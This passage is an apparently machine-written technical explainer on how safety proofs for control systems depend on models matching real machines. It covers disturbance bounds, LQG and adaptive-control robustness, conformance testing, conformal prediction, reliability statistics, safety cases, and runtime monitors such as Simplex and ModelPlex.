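The same idea works for any plant with a control barrier function h. Write the plant as x′ = F(x, u) + w, where w is a disturbance whose size is at most δ. The rate of change of h now has an extra term, (∂h/∂x)·w. It does most harm when the disturbance pushes the plant straight towards the edge of the safe set, and then it equals −δ times the size of the gradient ∂h/∂x, which measures how steeply h changes with the state. The command therefore has to satisfy

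(∂h/∂x)·F(x, u) − δ·|∂h/∂x| ≥ −α(h).

For the tank, h = m − x has a gradient of size 1, and with α(h) = h/ε the condition becomes the tightened rule.

The gradient matters more for the car heading for a wall, where the margin is the distance minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second with b = 8, each extra metre per second of speed reduces the margin by v/b = 2.5 metres. Suppose the road slopes down about 5 per cent, which adds 0.5 metres per second squared. Even under full braking, the margin then shrinks at 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 metres per second. A car with no margin left has no command that satisfies the new condition, so subtracting the extra term isn't enough. The engineer also has to choose a new h, calculated with b = 7.5, which raises the stopping distance from 25 to 26.7 metres.

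She can also leave the rule unchanged and calculate how far the plant can leave the safe set. If the controller ensures h′ ≥ −γh in the model, and the gradient has size 1, then the real plant satisfies h′ ≥ −γh − δ. When h falls to −δ/γ, the right-hand side is zero and h can't fall any further. The plant therefore stays in the larger set h ≥ −δ/γ, which shrinks to the safe set as δ goes to zero. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety.

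For the tank, γ = 1/ε and the excess is δε, as before. If the tank's rim is at 10.2 litres, the unchanged rule is safe for any inflow up to 0.2 litres per second, and the engineer doesn't have to choose δ in advance. But the controller must keep satisfying the condition outside the safe set, because if it switched off at 10 litres, the rain would keep filling the tank.

### How fast predictions go wrong

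Mismatch makes the predictions of reachability tools worse the further ahead they look. Suppose that the real rate of change differs from the model's by at most δ. A gap opens between the real state and the predicted one, and it can then widen for another reason, because the plant may behave differently at the two states. Let L be the largest difference between the model's rates of change at two states, per unit of distance between them. The gap then grows at a rate of at most δ + L × gap, which gives

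gap ≤ (δ/L)·(e^(Lt) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the gap is at most 0.17 after one second, 0.64 after two and 14.7 after five.

Whether the gap gets that large depends on the plant. A broomstick standing on its end falls faster the further it leans, so a small error in the predicted angle grows roughly as the formula allows. In the plant x′ = −x, L is also 1, but the gap never exceeds 0.1 because the pull towards zero also brings the real and predicted states together. The formula's bound is correct for this plant but far larger than the actual gap. For the tank between two control actions, the flow doesn't depend on the level, so L is zero and the gap is at most δt.

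Proofs that use invariants have an advantage when there are disturbances because they only require predictions as far as the next measurement. If that comes after a tenth of a second, the bound for δ = 0.1 and L = 1 is about 0.01.

### Errors that depend on the commands

A single number δ describes a bad valve poorly, because the error depends on the controller's command. Suppose the valve passes 1 + Δ times the flow the controller sets. A command of 0.1 then adds an unexpected 0.1Δ litres. One second later the controller measures this excess and commands −0.1Δ, and the valve adds an error of −0.1Δ². Each cycle multiplies the error by Δ and reverses its sign, so the error soon disappears if Δ = 0.2 but grows if Δ = 1.2. In the second case, a level that starts at 9.9 litres goes to 10.12, 9.86 and 10.17, and the swings widen until the width of the pipe limits them to about half a litre either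 side of 10.

The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which a machine remains stable even when it departs from its model. The gain of a system is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. An engineer divides the real machine into two parts, the closed loop as modelled and everything the model leaves out. The output of each part is an input to the other. If the product of their gains, g, is less than 1, an error shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and the whole machine is stable. The error adds up to at most 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g), times its original size, which is twice the size for g = 0.5 and ten times for g = 0.9.

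To use the theorem, an engineer needs a limit on the gain of the omitted dynamics, but not their equations. In the tank, the modelled loop has a gain of 1, because the controller corrects for an unexpected 0.1 litres by changing the flow by 0.1 litres per second. The late valve can have a gain of 2, because when the command changes from +1 to −1 litres per second, the valve still lets in one litre per second, so the flow is wrong by two. The product of the two gains is 2, so the theorem's condition fails.

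A machine can fail the condition and still be stable. If the controller uses only half of its allowance, the product of the two gains is still 2, but the swings die out. Engineers get less pessimistic answers by comparing the gains at each frequency, because the valve's error is large only when commands change quickly.

### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s control engineers had a method for designing the optimal controller for a linear plant with random noise, meaning the one with the lowest average penalty for deviations and control effort. If sensors measure the whole state, this controller also tolerates errors in the model. It remains stable with actuators at half the strength the model assumes, or at any greater strength. The range of strengths a controller tolerates is its gain margin, which for the tank's controller runs from 0 to 2. In most machines the sensors measure only part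 of the state, so engineers added a Kalman filter, a program that uses the plant model to estimate the rest from noisy readings. The combination, called an LQG regulator, is also optimal for its model.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled whether the combination guaranteed any margin. The whole abstract is "There are none." His example has two state variables, one command and one sensor. Let k be the ratio between the actuator's real strength and its strength in the model. The loop is unstable unless

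1 + (1 − k)·A·C > 0, with A = 2 + √(4 + q) and C = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the designer's penalty on deviations, relative to a penalty of 1 on control effort, and σ is the strength of the noise acting on the plant. The system is stable only if k, the ratio of the actuator's actual strength to its modelled strength, stays below 1 + 1/(AC). With q = σ = 1, the limit is 1.056, so an actuator 6 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, an actuator 0.01 per cent too strong makes it unstable.

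The optimality theorem still holds, but it compares controllers for one exact plant, and no real actuator matches its model to a hundredth of a per cent. Doyle noted that engineers had often lowered the penalty on control effort or assumed more noise, believing this made a design less sensitive. In his example, both changes reduce the margin. He concluded that designers had to test the margins of each LQG design separately, and suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality to improve them.

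### Adaptive controllers in the 1980s

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs to compensate for wrong parameters. In the late 1970s several researchers proved that such controllers were stable for classes of plants with unknown parameters. But Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all the proofs assumed the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's number of state variables and its exact relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the command and the measured output. Real plants always have some fast dynamics, such as the bending of a frame or the lag of a valve, that the designer has left out of this count.

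The weak point was the adjustment mechanism. It multiplies the tracking error by another signal in the loop, adds up the product over time, and uses the running total as a controller setting. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, the product of the two waves averages ½·a·c·cos φ. This is usually not zero, so the total drifts. With a = 0.1, c = 1 and φ = 0, it grows by 0.05 every second, or 3 every minute. Because the setting multiplies signals that go to the plant, the feedback gets stronger until it excites the omitted dynamics and the system becomes unstable.

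Rohrs and colleagues found two sources of such waves. One is a command that contains a wave of an unfavourable frequency. The other is an outside disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one. They gave the 60-hertz hum of the American electricity supply as an example. They proved that the adjustment mechanism has infinite gain, so the small-gain condition fails however little the model leaves out. Failing that condition doesn't by itself prove instability. They acknowledged that the rest of their argument was somewhat heuristic and supported it with simulations. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice.

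Rohrs and colleagues (1985) had already caused years of discussion, so the journal that printed the paper added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control. Decades later, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues still described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. Their solution, for linear plants in which sensors measure the whole state, keeps the adjustable settings inside a fixed boundary, which stops the drift.

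### Landing a drone

Subtracting a worst-case δ from every command is wasteful if the disturbance is usually small. The controller can instead estimate the disturbance and cancel it. If the tank's level is 0.1 litres higher than predicted after one second, the controller can infer an inflow of 0.1 litres per second and reduce its next command by that amount. An extended state observer treats the disturbance as one more unknown and continuously estimates it from the difference between predicted and measured motion.

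*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) combines such an observer with a small neural network on a four-rotor drone. Close to the ground, the air from the rotors pushes the drone up, so a simple controller stops too high. The network predicts this push from the drone's height, speed, thrust and tilt, and the observer corrects the network's errors. The table gives the average error in height over five landings, in centimetres. The network's training data came from landings over flat ground and did not include the slope.

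| Controller | Flat ground | Next to a slope |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedback | 10.95 | Not reported |
| With the network | 2.49 | 3.74 |
| With the observer | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.37 | 1.53 |

On flat ground the combination of observer and network performed best, but next to the slope the observer did better alone. Results near the slope varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.07 centimetres for the combination. In fast manoeuvres close to the ground, the combination's error (4.09) was no better than that of simple feedback (4.08), and the observer alone had a lower error (1.91). After the researchers retrained the network on 30 seconds of these flights, the combination's error fell to 0.89. A rival design that replaced the observer with a neural network became unstable and couldn't finish the course.

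Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem that uses a small-gain condition. Because the drone's motion affects the network's inputs and the network's output affects the motion, the network must not react too sharply to small changes in its inputs. They limit this sensitivity during training. Lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the error next to the slope from 1.53 to 0.63 centimetres but raised it on flat ground from 0.37 to 0.71 centimetres.

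The theorem shows that the tracking error eventually stays below some bound. It is not a safety certificate, and Zhang and colleagues don't calculate the bound for their drone. The theorem also assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. The push from the ground depends on the drone's height, so how fast the push changes depends on the drone's motion, which the theorem is supposed to limit.

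### The Airbus recall of 2025

All the theorems so far assume that the computer issues the commands its program prescribes. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, this lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was passing from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. ELACs move the surfaces that make the aircraft pitch and roll. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which summarises the American investigators' preliminary report, the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

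On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The fault affected elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) running software version L104. In *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that the fix might affect about 6,000 A320 jets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November, allowing only up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The remedy was an earlier software version, L103+. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, gives the worst case as an elevator movement that could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

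Dewi Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, explains the fault as a single event upset. A high-energy particle hits a memory cell or processor and flips a bit between 0 and 1, causing an error like the wrong bit in the tank's computer.

The cause of this event is less certain. Radiation experts at the University of Surrey found the reference to "intense" solar radiation puzzling, because the aircraft would have met only normal levels for its altitude that day. The large increase came on 11 November, when a solar storm briefly raised radiation at high altitude to nearly ten times the normal level, according to the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*. EASA's directive of July 2026 still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

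Which assumption failed depends on whether only a solar storm can cause the fault. If so, airlines could avoid it by not flying during storms. If ordinary radiation is enough, the fault can happen on any flight, and the false assumption is about the computer and its software.

A disturbance bound on the plant does not protect against corrupted commands. An engineer might allow for the strongest gust an aircraft will meet, but a corrupted command can move the elevator much further than any gust would. To cover such faults in a proof, she has to assume limits on how long they last and how often they occur. If a wrong command can fill the tank at one litre per second for one cycle, the controller has to keep the level at 9 litres or less, but no level is safe if wrong commands can follow one another without limit.

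### The bound as a new assumption

The tightened rule for the tank assumes that the inflow never exceeds δ, which no proof about the tank can establish. This still improves on the old assumption that no other water comes in, which is false of any tank without a lid, because the inflow may in fact stay within a limit such as 0.1 litres per second. If it rains harder than that, the certificate fails as before, and the engineer needs another bound. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system may be infinitely far from the model, so some bound always has to come from outside the proof.

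A very large δ makes the controller too cautious, because it must always act as if the worst were about to happen. In dry weather, a controller with δ = 0.1 fills the tank to 9.9 litres, but one with δ = 1 fills it only to 9 litres. With δ above 1, the inflow can exceed what the pipe drains, and no controller can keep the tank safe. The collision avoidance proofs have the same difficulty. When they allowed for a pilot who accelerates downwards before complying with a climb advisory, the advisory was provably safe only at distances longer than those of typical encounters.

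For other machines, a large bound rules out the task. Suppose a delivery drone 50 centimetres wide has to fly through a doorway 80 centimetres wide, which leaves 15 centimetres on each side. If gusts can push it at most 10 centimetres off course before the controller corrects it, an engineer can prove that it will get through without touching the frame. If she assumes 20 centimetres to be on the safe side, she can prove the drone safe only if it stays outside. The right figure depends on the wind in that doorway, so somebody has to measure it.

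## Evidence that a model covers the machine

Before a machine goes into service, engineers can run it next to its model. They start both from the same state, give both the same commands and compare the results. The two records never agree exactly, so the engineers have to decide what kind of agreement they want. The useful kinds let them carry a property that they have proved for the model over to the machine. Engineers call such a relation conformance. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a survey, compares many versions of it and advises on which to choose. Most of them belong to one of these groups:

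| Relation | What has to agree | What carries over to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Each run of the machine stays near the model's run, in time and in value | Weaker versions of the proved properties |
| Containment | Every measurement lies in the set of values that the model predicts for that moment | Proofs that the measured values never enter an unsafe set |
| Probabilistic conformance | Runs are close with at least a stated probability, or both systems satisfy the same formulas about equally often | Probabilities of satisfying a property, with an allowance for the difference |

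### Closeness in time and value

Suppose the model of the tank shuts its valve instantly and the real valve shuts a twentieth of a second later. In that interval the two flows may differ by a litre per second, although the two tanks behave almost identically. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore allows for errors in time as well as in value. Two recorded runs are (τ, ε)-close if, for every point in either run, the other run has a point less than τ earlier or later whose value differs by less than ε. With τ set to a tenth of a second, the valve's delay is within the tolerance.

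Two systems conform if their runs are close for every starting state and every input. Nobody can test them all, so Abbas and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the input that drives the two systems furthest apart. If the search finds nothing, the systems may still not conform. In one experiment, the researchers altered a benchmark model in fifteen ways and searched for runs in which the altered version was in a different mode from the original for more than half a second. For one of the smaller alterations, only 13 of 20 searches found such a run, although each could run up to 500 tests. The method treats the second system as a black box, so engineers could use it on a physical machine, but all the experiments compared one simulation with another.

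A property of the model carries over to a close system only in a weaker form. If the level in the model never exceeds 9.9 litres and ε is 0.1, the real level never exceeds 10, so the engineer has to prove a slightly stricter limit than she needs. Deadlines also loosen. If the pump in the model always starts within two seconds of an alarm, the engineer can promise only 2 + 2τ seconds for the real pump, because the real alarm may come up to τ before the model's alarm and the real pump may start up to τ after the model's pump. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for weakening formulas to allow for these differences. *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance* (Gazda and Mousavi, 2020) shows that those rules weaken formulas more than necessary and gives tighter ones.

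Closeness can also overlook the order of events. If a real lamp flashes red and then green in less than time τ, and the lamp in the model flashes green and then red, the two runs count as close. The Skorokhod metric avoids this because it matches runs by stretching or squeezing the time axis of one, which cannot reorder events. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) proves that a broad class of timed properties also carries over under this metric.

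### Containment in the model's predictions

A model with a disturbance bound predicts a set of possible values for each moment. Conformance can mean that every measurement falls inside the set predicted for its moment. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues formalised this relation as reachset conformance in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*. If the predicted sets never touch the unsafe region, the measured values don't either, and the safety property carries over without weakening.

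This is weaker than premise 2, which says that every run of the machine is a run of the model. Suppose a model allows the tank to stay at 4 litres forever or at 6 litres forever, and nothing else. If a real tank's level moves from 4 litres to 6 between two measurements, both measurements lie inside the predicted set, although the model has no such run. A proof that the level stays below 10 litres still holds for this tank, but a proof that the level never changes does not.

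Containment compares predictions with measurements, and the measurements may be wrong. If a float always reads 0.3 litres too low, its readings still rise and fall exactly as the model x′ = f predicts until the water reaches the rim, because the flow in that model doesn't depend on the level.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* how to build a conformant model from test data. They start with an ordinary model that makes a single prediction and add uncertain quantities where it may be wrong, so that it predicts a set of outcomes. A computer then looks for the smallest limits on these quantities that keep every measurement inside the predicted sets.

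For the tank, the uncertain quantities could be an unknown inflow of up to α litres per second and a reading error of up to β litres. Suppose the readings differ from the predictions by 0.06 litres after one second, 0.08 after two and 0.10 after three. The inflow can explain α more litres with each second and the reading error can explain β at any time, so the limits have to satisfy

α + β ≥ 0.06, 2α + β ≥ 0.08, 3α + β ≥ 0.10.

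With α = 0.06 and β = 0, all three conditions hold, but the model allows an error of 0.18 litres after three seconds, more than is needed to cover the data. The smallest sets overall come from α = 0.02 and β = 0.04, which meet all three conditions exactly. Finding these values is a linear program, because the quantity to minimise and the conditions are linear, and computers can solve very large linear programs.

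The fitted sets contain every past test by construction. For a new test, Lützow and colleagues prove that the probability of containment is, on average, at least

1 − p/(n + 1),

where n is the number of tests and p the number of fitted limits. With the two limits α and β and 99 tests, that is 98 per cent. The reason is roughly that only a few tests determine the fit. Imagine fitting the limits to all 100 tests, including the new one. At most two of the 100 hold the limits in place, and removing any other test would leave the limits as they are. The new test can therefore fall outside the sets only if it is one of those two, which has a probability of at most 2/100.

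The argument assumes that the new test is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 tests is equally likely. The guarantee also holds only on average, so an unlucky collection of tests can give sets that contain fewer future runs than the formula predicts.

### A brake on a test bench

Lützow and colleagues tried their method on a car brake, whose friction depends on temperature, water, rust and earlier use. They recorded eight tests and fitted six limits to six of them. The resulting sets also contained the other two tests. An ordinary model fitted to the same six tests had much larger errors than models fitted to each test separately, so a single prediction could not work for all conditions.

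The formula gives little assurance here. With six limits and six tests, it guarantees an average of only 14 per cent (1 − 6/7). Reaching 99.9 per cent with six limits would take 5,999 tests. All eight tests also used the same command, a single stop from 100 kilometres per hour at a pressure of 54 bar, so they are not exchangeable with gentle braking in traffic. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests, with different commands.

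Lützow and colleagues also doubled one setting in the brake's pressure controller, as a late software update might. The pressure then built up faster, and for part of the stop it left the sets that the old model predicted. One new test was enough to refit the limits, one of which grew from 0.27 to 0.73. The new sets contain the new test because the limits were refitted to it, so this is almost no evidence that they will contain the next stop. Until there are enough measurements of the changed machine, an engineer can only widen the limits by judgement, and Lützow and colleagues state that no statistical guarantee applies in the meantime.

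### Joining components

Manufacturers buy parts from different suppliers and would like to test them separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting conformant components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves reachset conformance, and therefore so does any combination of these connections.

In the brake, a hydraulic unit produces pressure and the pads turn it into torque. If the real pressure lies inside the set that the hydraulic model predicts, then running the friction model on that whole set covers the pressure that the real pads receive. The same reasoning works step by step in a feedback loop, where a component's output affects its own later input, provided that the input at each time step depends only on outputs from earlier steps. Without that delay the argument would be circular, because showing that the output lies in its predicted set would require first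 showing the same for the input, and vice versa.

Analysing components separately takes 30 analyses for three components with ten versions each, instead of 1,000 for all the combinations. The predictions get wider, however, because the friction model has to allow for every pressure that the hydraulic model permits. The probabilities of failure also add up, so if two components each have a guarantee of 98 per cent, the assembled model has one of 96 per cent.

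The statistical result holds only if the tests of each component are exchangeable with what that component undergoes inside the finished machine, and a supplier may not know what that will be. The theorem also covers only the connections in the engineer's diagram. If a hot brake disc warms the hydraulic fluid and the diagram has no arrow for that effect, the assembled brake may not conform even if both components conformed in bench tests.

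### Conformance with probabilities

Many machines respond differently each time to the same commands. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) defines two such systems as (ε, δ)-conformant if the distance between their runs is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a model car stays at least one metre from every obstacle in 95 per cent of runs, and the real car stays within 0.7 metres of the model's path in 95 per cent of runs. The real car then stays at least 0.3 metres from every obstacle in at least 90 per cent of runs. The bound is 90 per cent because, in the worst case, the two kinds of failure never occur in the same run, so their probabilities add.

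*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) compares two systems by how often each satisfies a family of formulas, such as "the engine is ready within t seconds" for every t. The paper reports that a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain did not conform to the full model in start-up time. Larger neural networks that replaced a slower lane-keeping controller conformed to it in settling time, but a small one might not.

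Qin and colleagues object that two systems can agree in this sense while their individual runs look very different. If a model car and a real car each pass an obstacle on the left in half of their runs, the probabilities match, although the two cars may be on opposite sides of the road in any given run. This does not matter to someone who cares only about the formulas in the family, but properties outside the family do not carry over.

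### Conformal prediction

To find ε from data, Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. An engineer runs the model and the machine together k times, records the largest error in each run and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, she takes the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 runs and δ = 0.05, that is position 19, the largest error so far. The method works because the error in the next run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the new ranking, so the probability that it exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 runs at this δ, the required position is beyond the end of the list and the method gives no limit.

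The method does not assume that the distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve. In a simulation of a simple car, Qin and colleagues obtained a limit of 0.78 from 50 runs and a tighter limit of 0.71 from 3,000. On 1,000 fresh runs, the first limit held in 98.7 per cent and the second in 95.2 per cent, both above the target of 95 per cent.

The guarantee depends on future runs resembling the calibration runs. If all 19 runs of the tank took place in dry weather, the limit on the unexplained inflow is not guaranteed to hold when it rains. Even without such a change, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of runs. If one run in ten is at night, a limit that always holds by day and fails half the time at night still holds in 95 per cent of runs.

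Engineers can break the assumption themselves if small measured errors lead them to let the controller work closer to the edge of the safe region, where the machine goes through states that no calibration run included. A machine may also behave differently under test. Wang and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which the software cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, so more laboratory tests would not have revealed the difference.

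Statisticians can correct for a change of conditions if they know what it will be. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble future conditions. If wet days will be more common, the wet days in the data count for more. But the method cannot correct for wet days if the data contain none.

It is harder to find an error limit that holds for every possible input at once. Qin and colleagues propose calibrating on a grid of inputs and taking the largest limit. Their proof starts from a 95 per cent probability that the error stays below the limit for each input, and concludes that the same probability holds for all inputs together. That does not follow in general, because the limit may fail for different inputs on different occasions. With a grid of ten inputs, adding up the 5 per cent failure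 probabilities would leave a guarantee of only 50 per cent.

### Three billion hours

For a failure probability of one in a billion, conformal prediction needs 999,999,999 calibration runs. Direct testing also needs very many trials. If a machine fails in each independent trial with probability q, it passes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) for small q. This probability falls to 5 per cent when qn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

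Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take 82 years, and the design would have to stay the same throughout.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to show that software is reliable enough without an impossible amount of testing. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, but they found that this also needs far too much testing. Another was to have several teams write the same program and let the computers vote. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently, two would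 very rarely fail at once. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson had shown that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Showing that the versions are independent enough would also take an impossible amount of testing.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a rational observer should believe. If she knows nothing about a program at first and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, she should put the probability that it will survive another T hours at about t/(t + T). After 1,000 failure-free hours, she should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of surviving a billion. She can believe in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if she had strong reasons to believe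 in it before the test.

Later work has asked whether a proof could be such a reason. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo start from a probability that the program has no faults. Suppose that engineers are 90 per cent sure of this because of a proof and the care they have taken. For the other 10 per cent, the method assumes whichever failure rate makes the prediction lowest. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then at least 97.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. The probability of surviving another 10t hours is at least 92.7 per cent, and this lower bound falls towards 90 per cent as the period grows. The method can support a decision to put a few machines into service and watch them, but it can't turn 90 per cent confidence that the program has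 no faults into a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) analyzes a complex main system with a simple backup. The combination fails only if both do. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the probability that the backup has any fault is also one in 1,000, then the combination fails with a probability of at most one in a million per demand. Unlike voting between versions, this argument doesn't require showing that the two systems fail independently, but it does require a numerical judgement of the probability that the backup has no faults.

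### Where the risk goes

For a certified machine, one can write down where the remaining risk lies. Let H be harm during a run, and let A be the statement that the adequacy assumption is true of that run. Either A is true or it is not, so

P(H) = P(H given A)·P(A) + P(H given not A)·P(not A).

Since P(A) and P(H given not A) are at most 1,

P(H) ≤ P(H given A) + P(not A).

If the proof is correct and the safety property covers the harm, P(H given A) is zero. The stated risk is then P(not A), the probability that the machine leaves the model. If the tank's controller allows for the largest inflow from the 19 calibration runs, and the inflow is the only assumption in doubt, the tank has at most a 5 per cent chance of overflowing on the next run. The true figure may be much lower, because a half-empty tank can take in a lot of rain without overflowing.

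The probability that at least one of a model's assumptions fails, P(not A), is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. If twenty assumptions each fail once in 10,000 hours, at least one of them could fail as often as once in 500 hours.

The 3/n limit applies to assumptions as well as to accidents. Suppose rain gauges at the tank have recorded a hundred years of weather, or 876,600 hours, and the rain never exceeded the bound. Even if the hours were independent, the upper limit on the rate would be 3/876,600, or about 3.4 in a million hours, which is more than 3,000 times the rate allowed for an airliner. To claim a lower rate, the engineer has to extrapolate using a theory of extreme rainfall, which is a further assumption.

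The decomposition still makes the evidence easier to collect. Breaches of an assumption are usually more common than accidents, so engineers can count them long before anyone is hurt. They can also test an assumption without the rest of the machine. For example, they can open and close a valve on a bench thousands of times a day without risking a flood. They can often choose a larger bound too, which makes P(not A) smaller but makes the controller more cautious.

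### Recording the doubt

Developers put such reasoning into safety cases, which are structured arguments. Rushby pointed out that these have to justify a proof's premises as well as its logic. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed stricter rules for safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Wherever an argument combines several smaller claims into a larger one, developers have to justify in a side-claim why the smaller claims are enough. Anyone who doubts a step records the doubt as a "defeater", which the developers have to answer or openly accept as a residual doubt. Developers may stop when they can think of no new information that would change the conclusion.

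In a case for the tank, the top claim would be that the tank never overflows. The KeYmaera X proof would support the subclaim that the model never overflows, and the rain records would support the subclaim that no more than 0.1 litres per second flows in from outside. A side-claim would separately state the adequacy assumption, that the model includes every way water can get into the tank, so that reviewers could challenge it. If a reviewer objected that a cleaner could leave a hose running, the developers could add the hose to the model, put a lid on the tank, or estimate how often cleaners do this and list it as a residual doubt.

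Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be logically sound before anyone attaches probabilities to it, because a precise figure can hide a missing step. The figures vary greatly in quality. The figure for rain comes from a century of measurements, the one for a sticking valve could come from bench tests, and the one for the cleaner would be a guess. The case has no entry for ways into the tank that no reviewer has thought of, and the only direct evidence about them is how long the tank has run without one turning up.

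## Checking the model while the system runs

A reviewer of the tank's safety case has to decide in advance whether water could get in by a route the model leaves out. Engineers can also make a smaller claim, that the model has been adequate so far in this run, and check it with a runtime monitor. The monitor compares each new measurement with the model, and as long as the two agree, the proof covers the run up to the latest measurement. If a cleaner leaves a hose running into the tank, the measurements stop fitting the model and the monitor raises an alarm, even if nobody who worked on the safety case thought of hoses.

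A monitor lowers the probability that a departure from the model leads to harm, which is 1 in the worst-case estimate of the risk, but it doesn't make departures rarer. Suppose the machine departs from its model once in 10,000 hours, and an alarm followed by the right reaction prevents harm in 99 of 100 such cases. Harm then occurs about once in a million hours. The figure of 99 needs separate evidence, because whatever causes the departure may also make the right reaction impossible.

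### The Simplex architecture

An alarm helps only if something else can take over. In 1998 Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade control software safely while the machine is in use. It combines an unverified complex controller, a simple fallback controller with a safety proof, and a monitor that chooses which one commands the actuators. The complex controller is in command nearly all the time. Its designers can make it as elaborate as they like, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback.

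The monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still succeed. The car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand over to the brakes at the first check where the distance is less than 27 metres. At 26 metres the brakes could still stop the car, but by the next check only 24 metres would be left.

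According to Mitsch and Platzer, Simplex switches away from the complex controller when it misses a deadline or breaks its specification, and assumes that the plant follows its model. On a tank, such a monitor would catch a program that opens the valve too far, but it would not catch rain adding water that the model leaves out.

### What ModelPlex compares

ModelPlex, the method that Mitsch and Platzer illustrate with the tank, also checks the plant. Monitoring the safety property itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, would raise an alarm too late, after the tank had already overflowed. Monitoring the invariant would also be too late, because the proof shows that the controller keeps the invariant true but not that it can restore it. In the tank, the invariant and the safety property are the same condition.

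ModelPlex instead checks whether the model allows the step from one state to the next. It uses three monitors, which run at different points in the control cycle. The table applies them to a tank that holds 9.5 litres. The controller acts every second and commands the highest flow its rule permits, 0.5 litres per second, while rain adds 0.1 litres per second.

| Monitor | What it compares | Result |
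|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor, before the command reaches the valve | The command with the model's rule for commands | 0.5 is within the limit of 0.5, so the command passes |
| Prediction monitor, at the same moment | The worst level that the command could lead to, given a bound δ on the deviation, with the safe range | With δ = 0.1, the level could reach 10.1, so the command fails |
| Model monitor, at the next measurement | The new measurement with the one the model predicts from the old one | The model predicts 10.0 and the float reads 10.1, so the alarm goes off |

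The controller monitor protects the tank against errors in the software. If the program had commanded 0.8 litres per second, the fallback's command would have replaced it before the valve moved. The check doesn't depend on how the water level changes afterward, so it can't detect rain.

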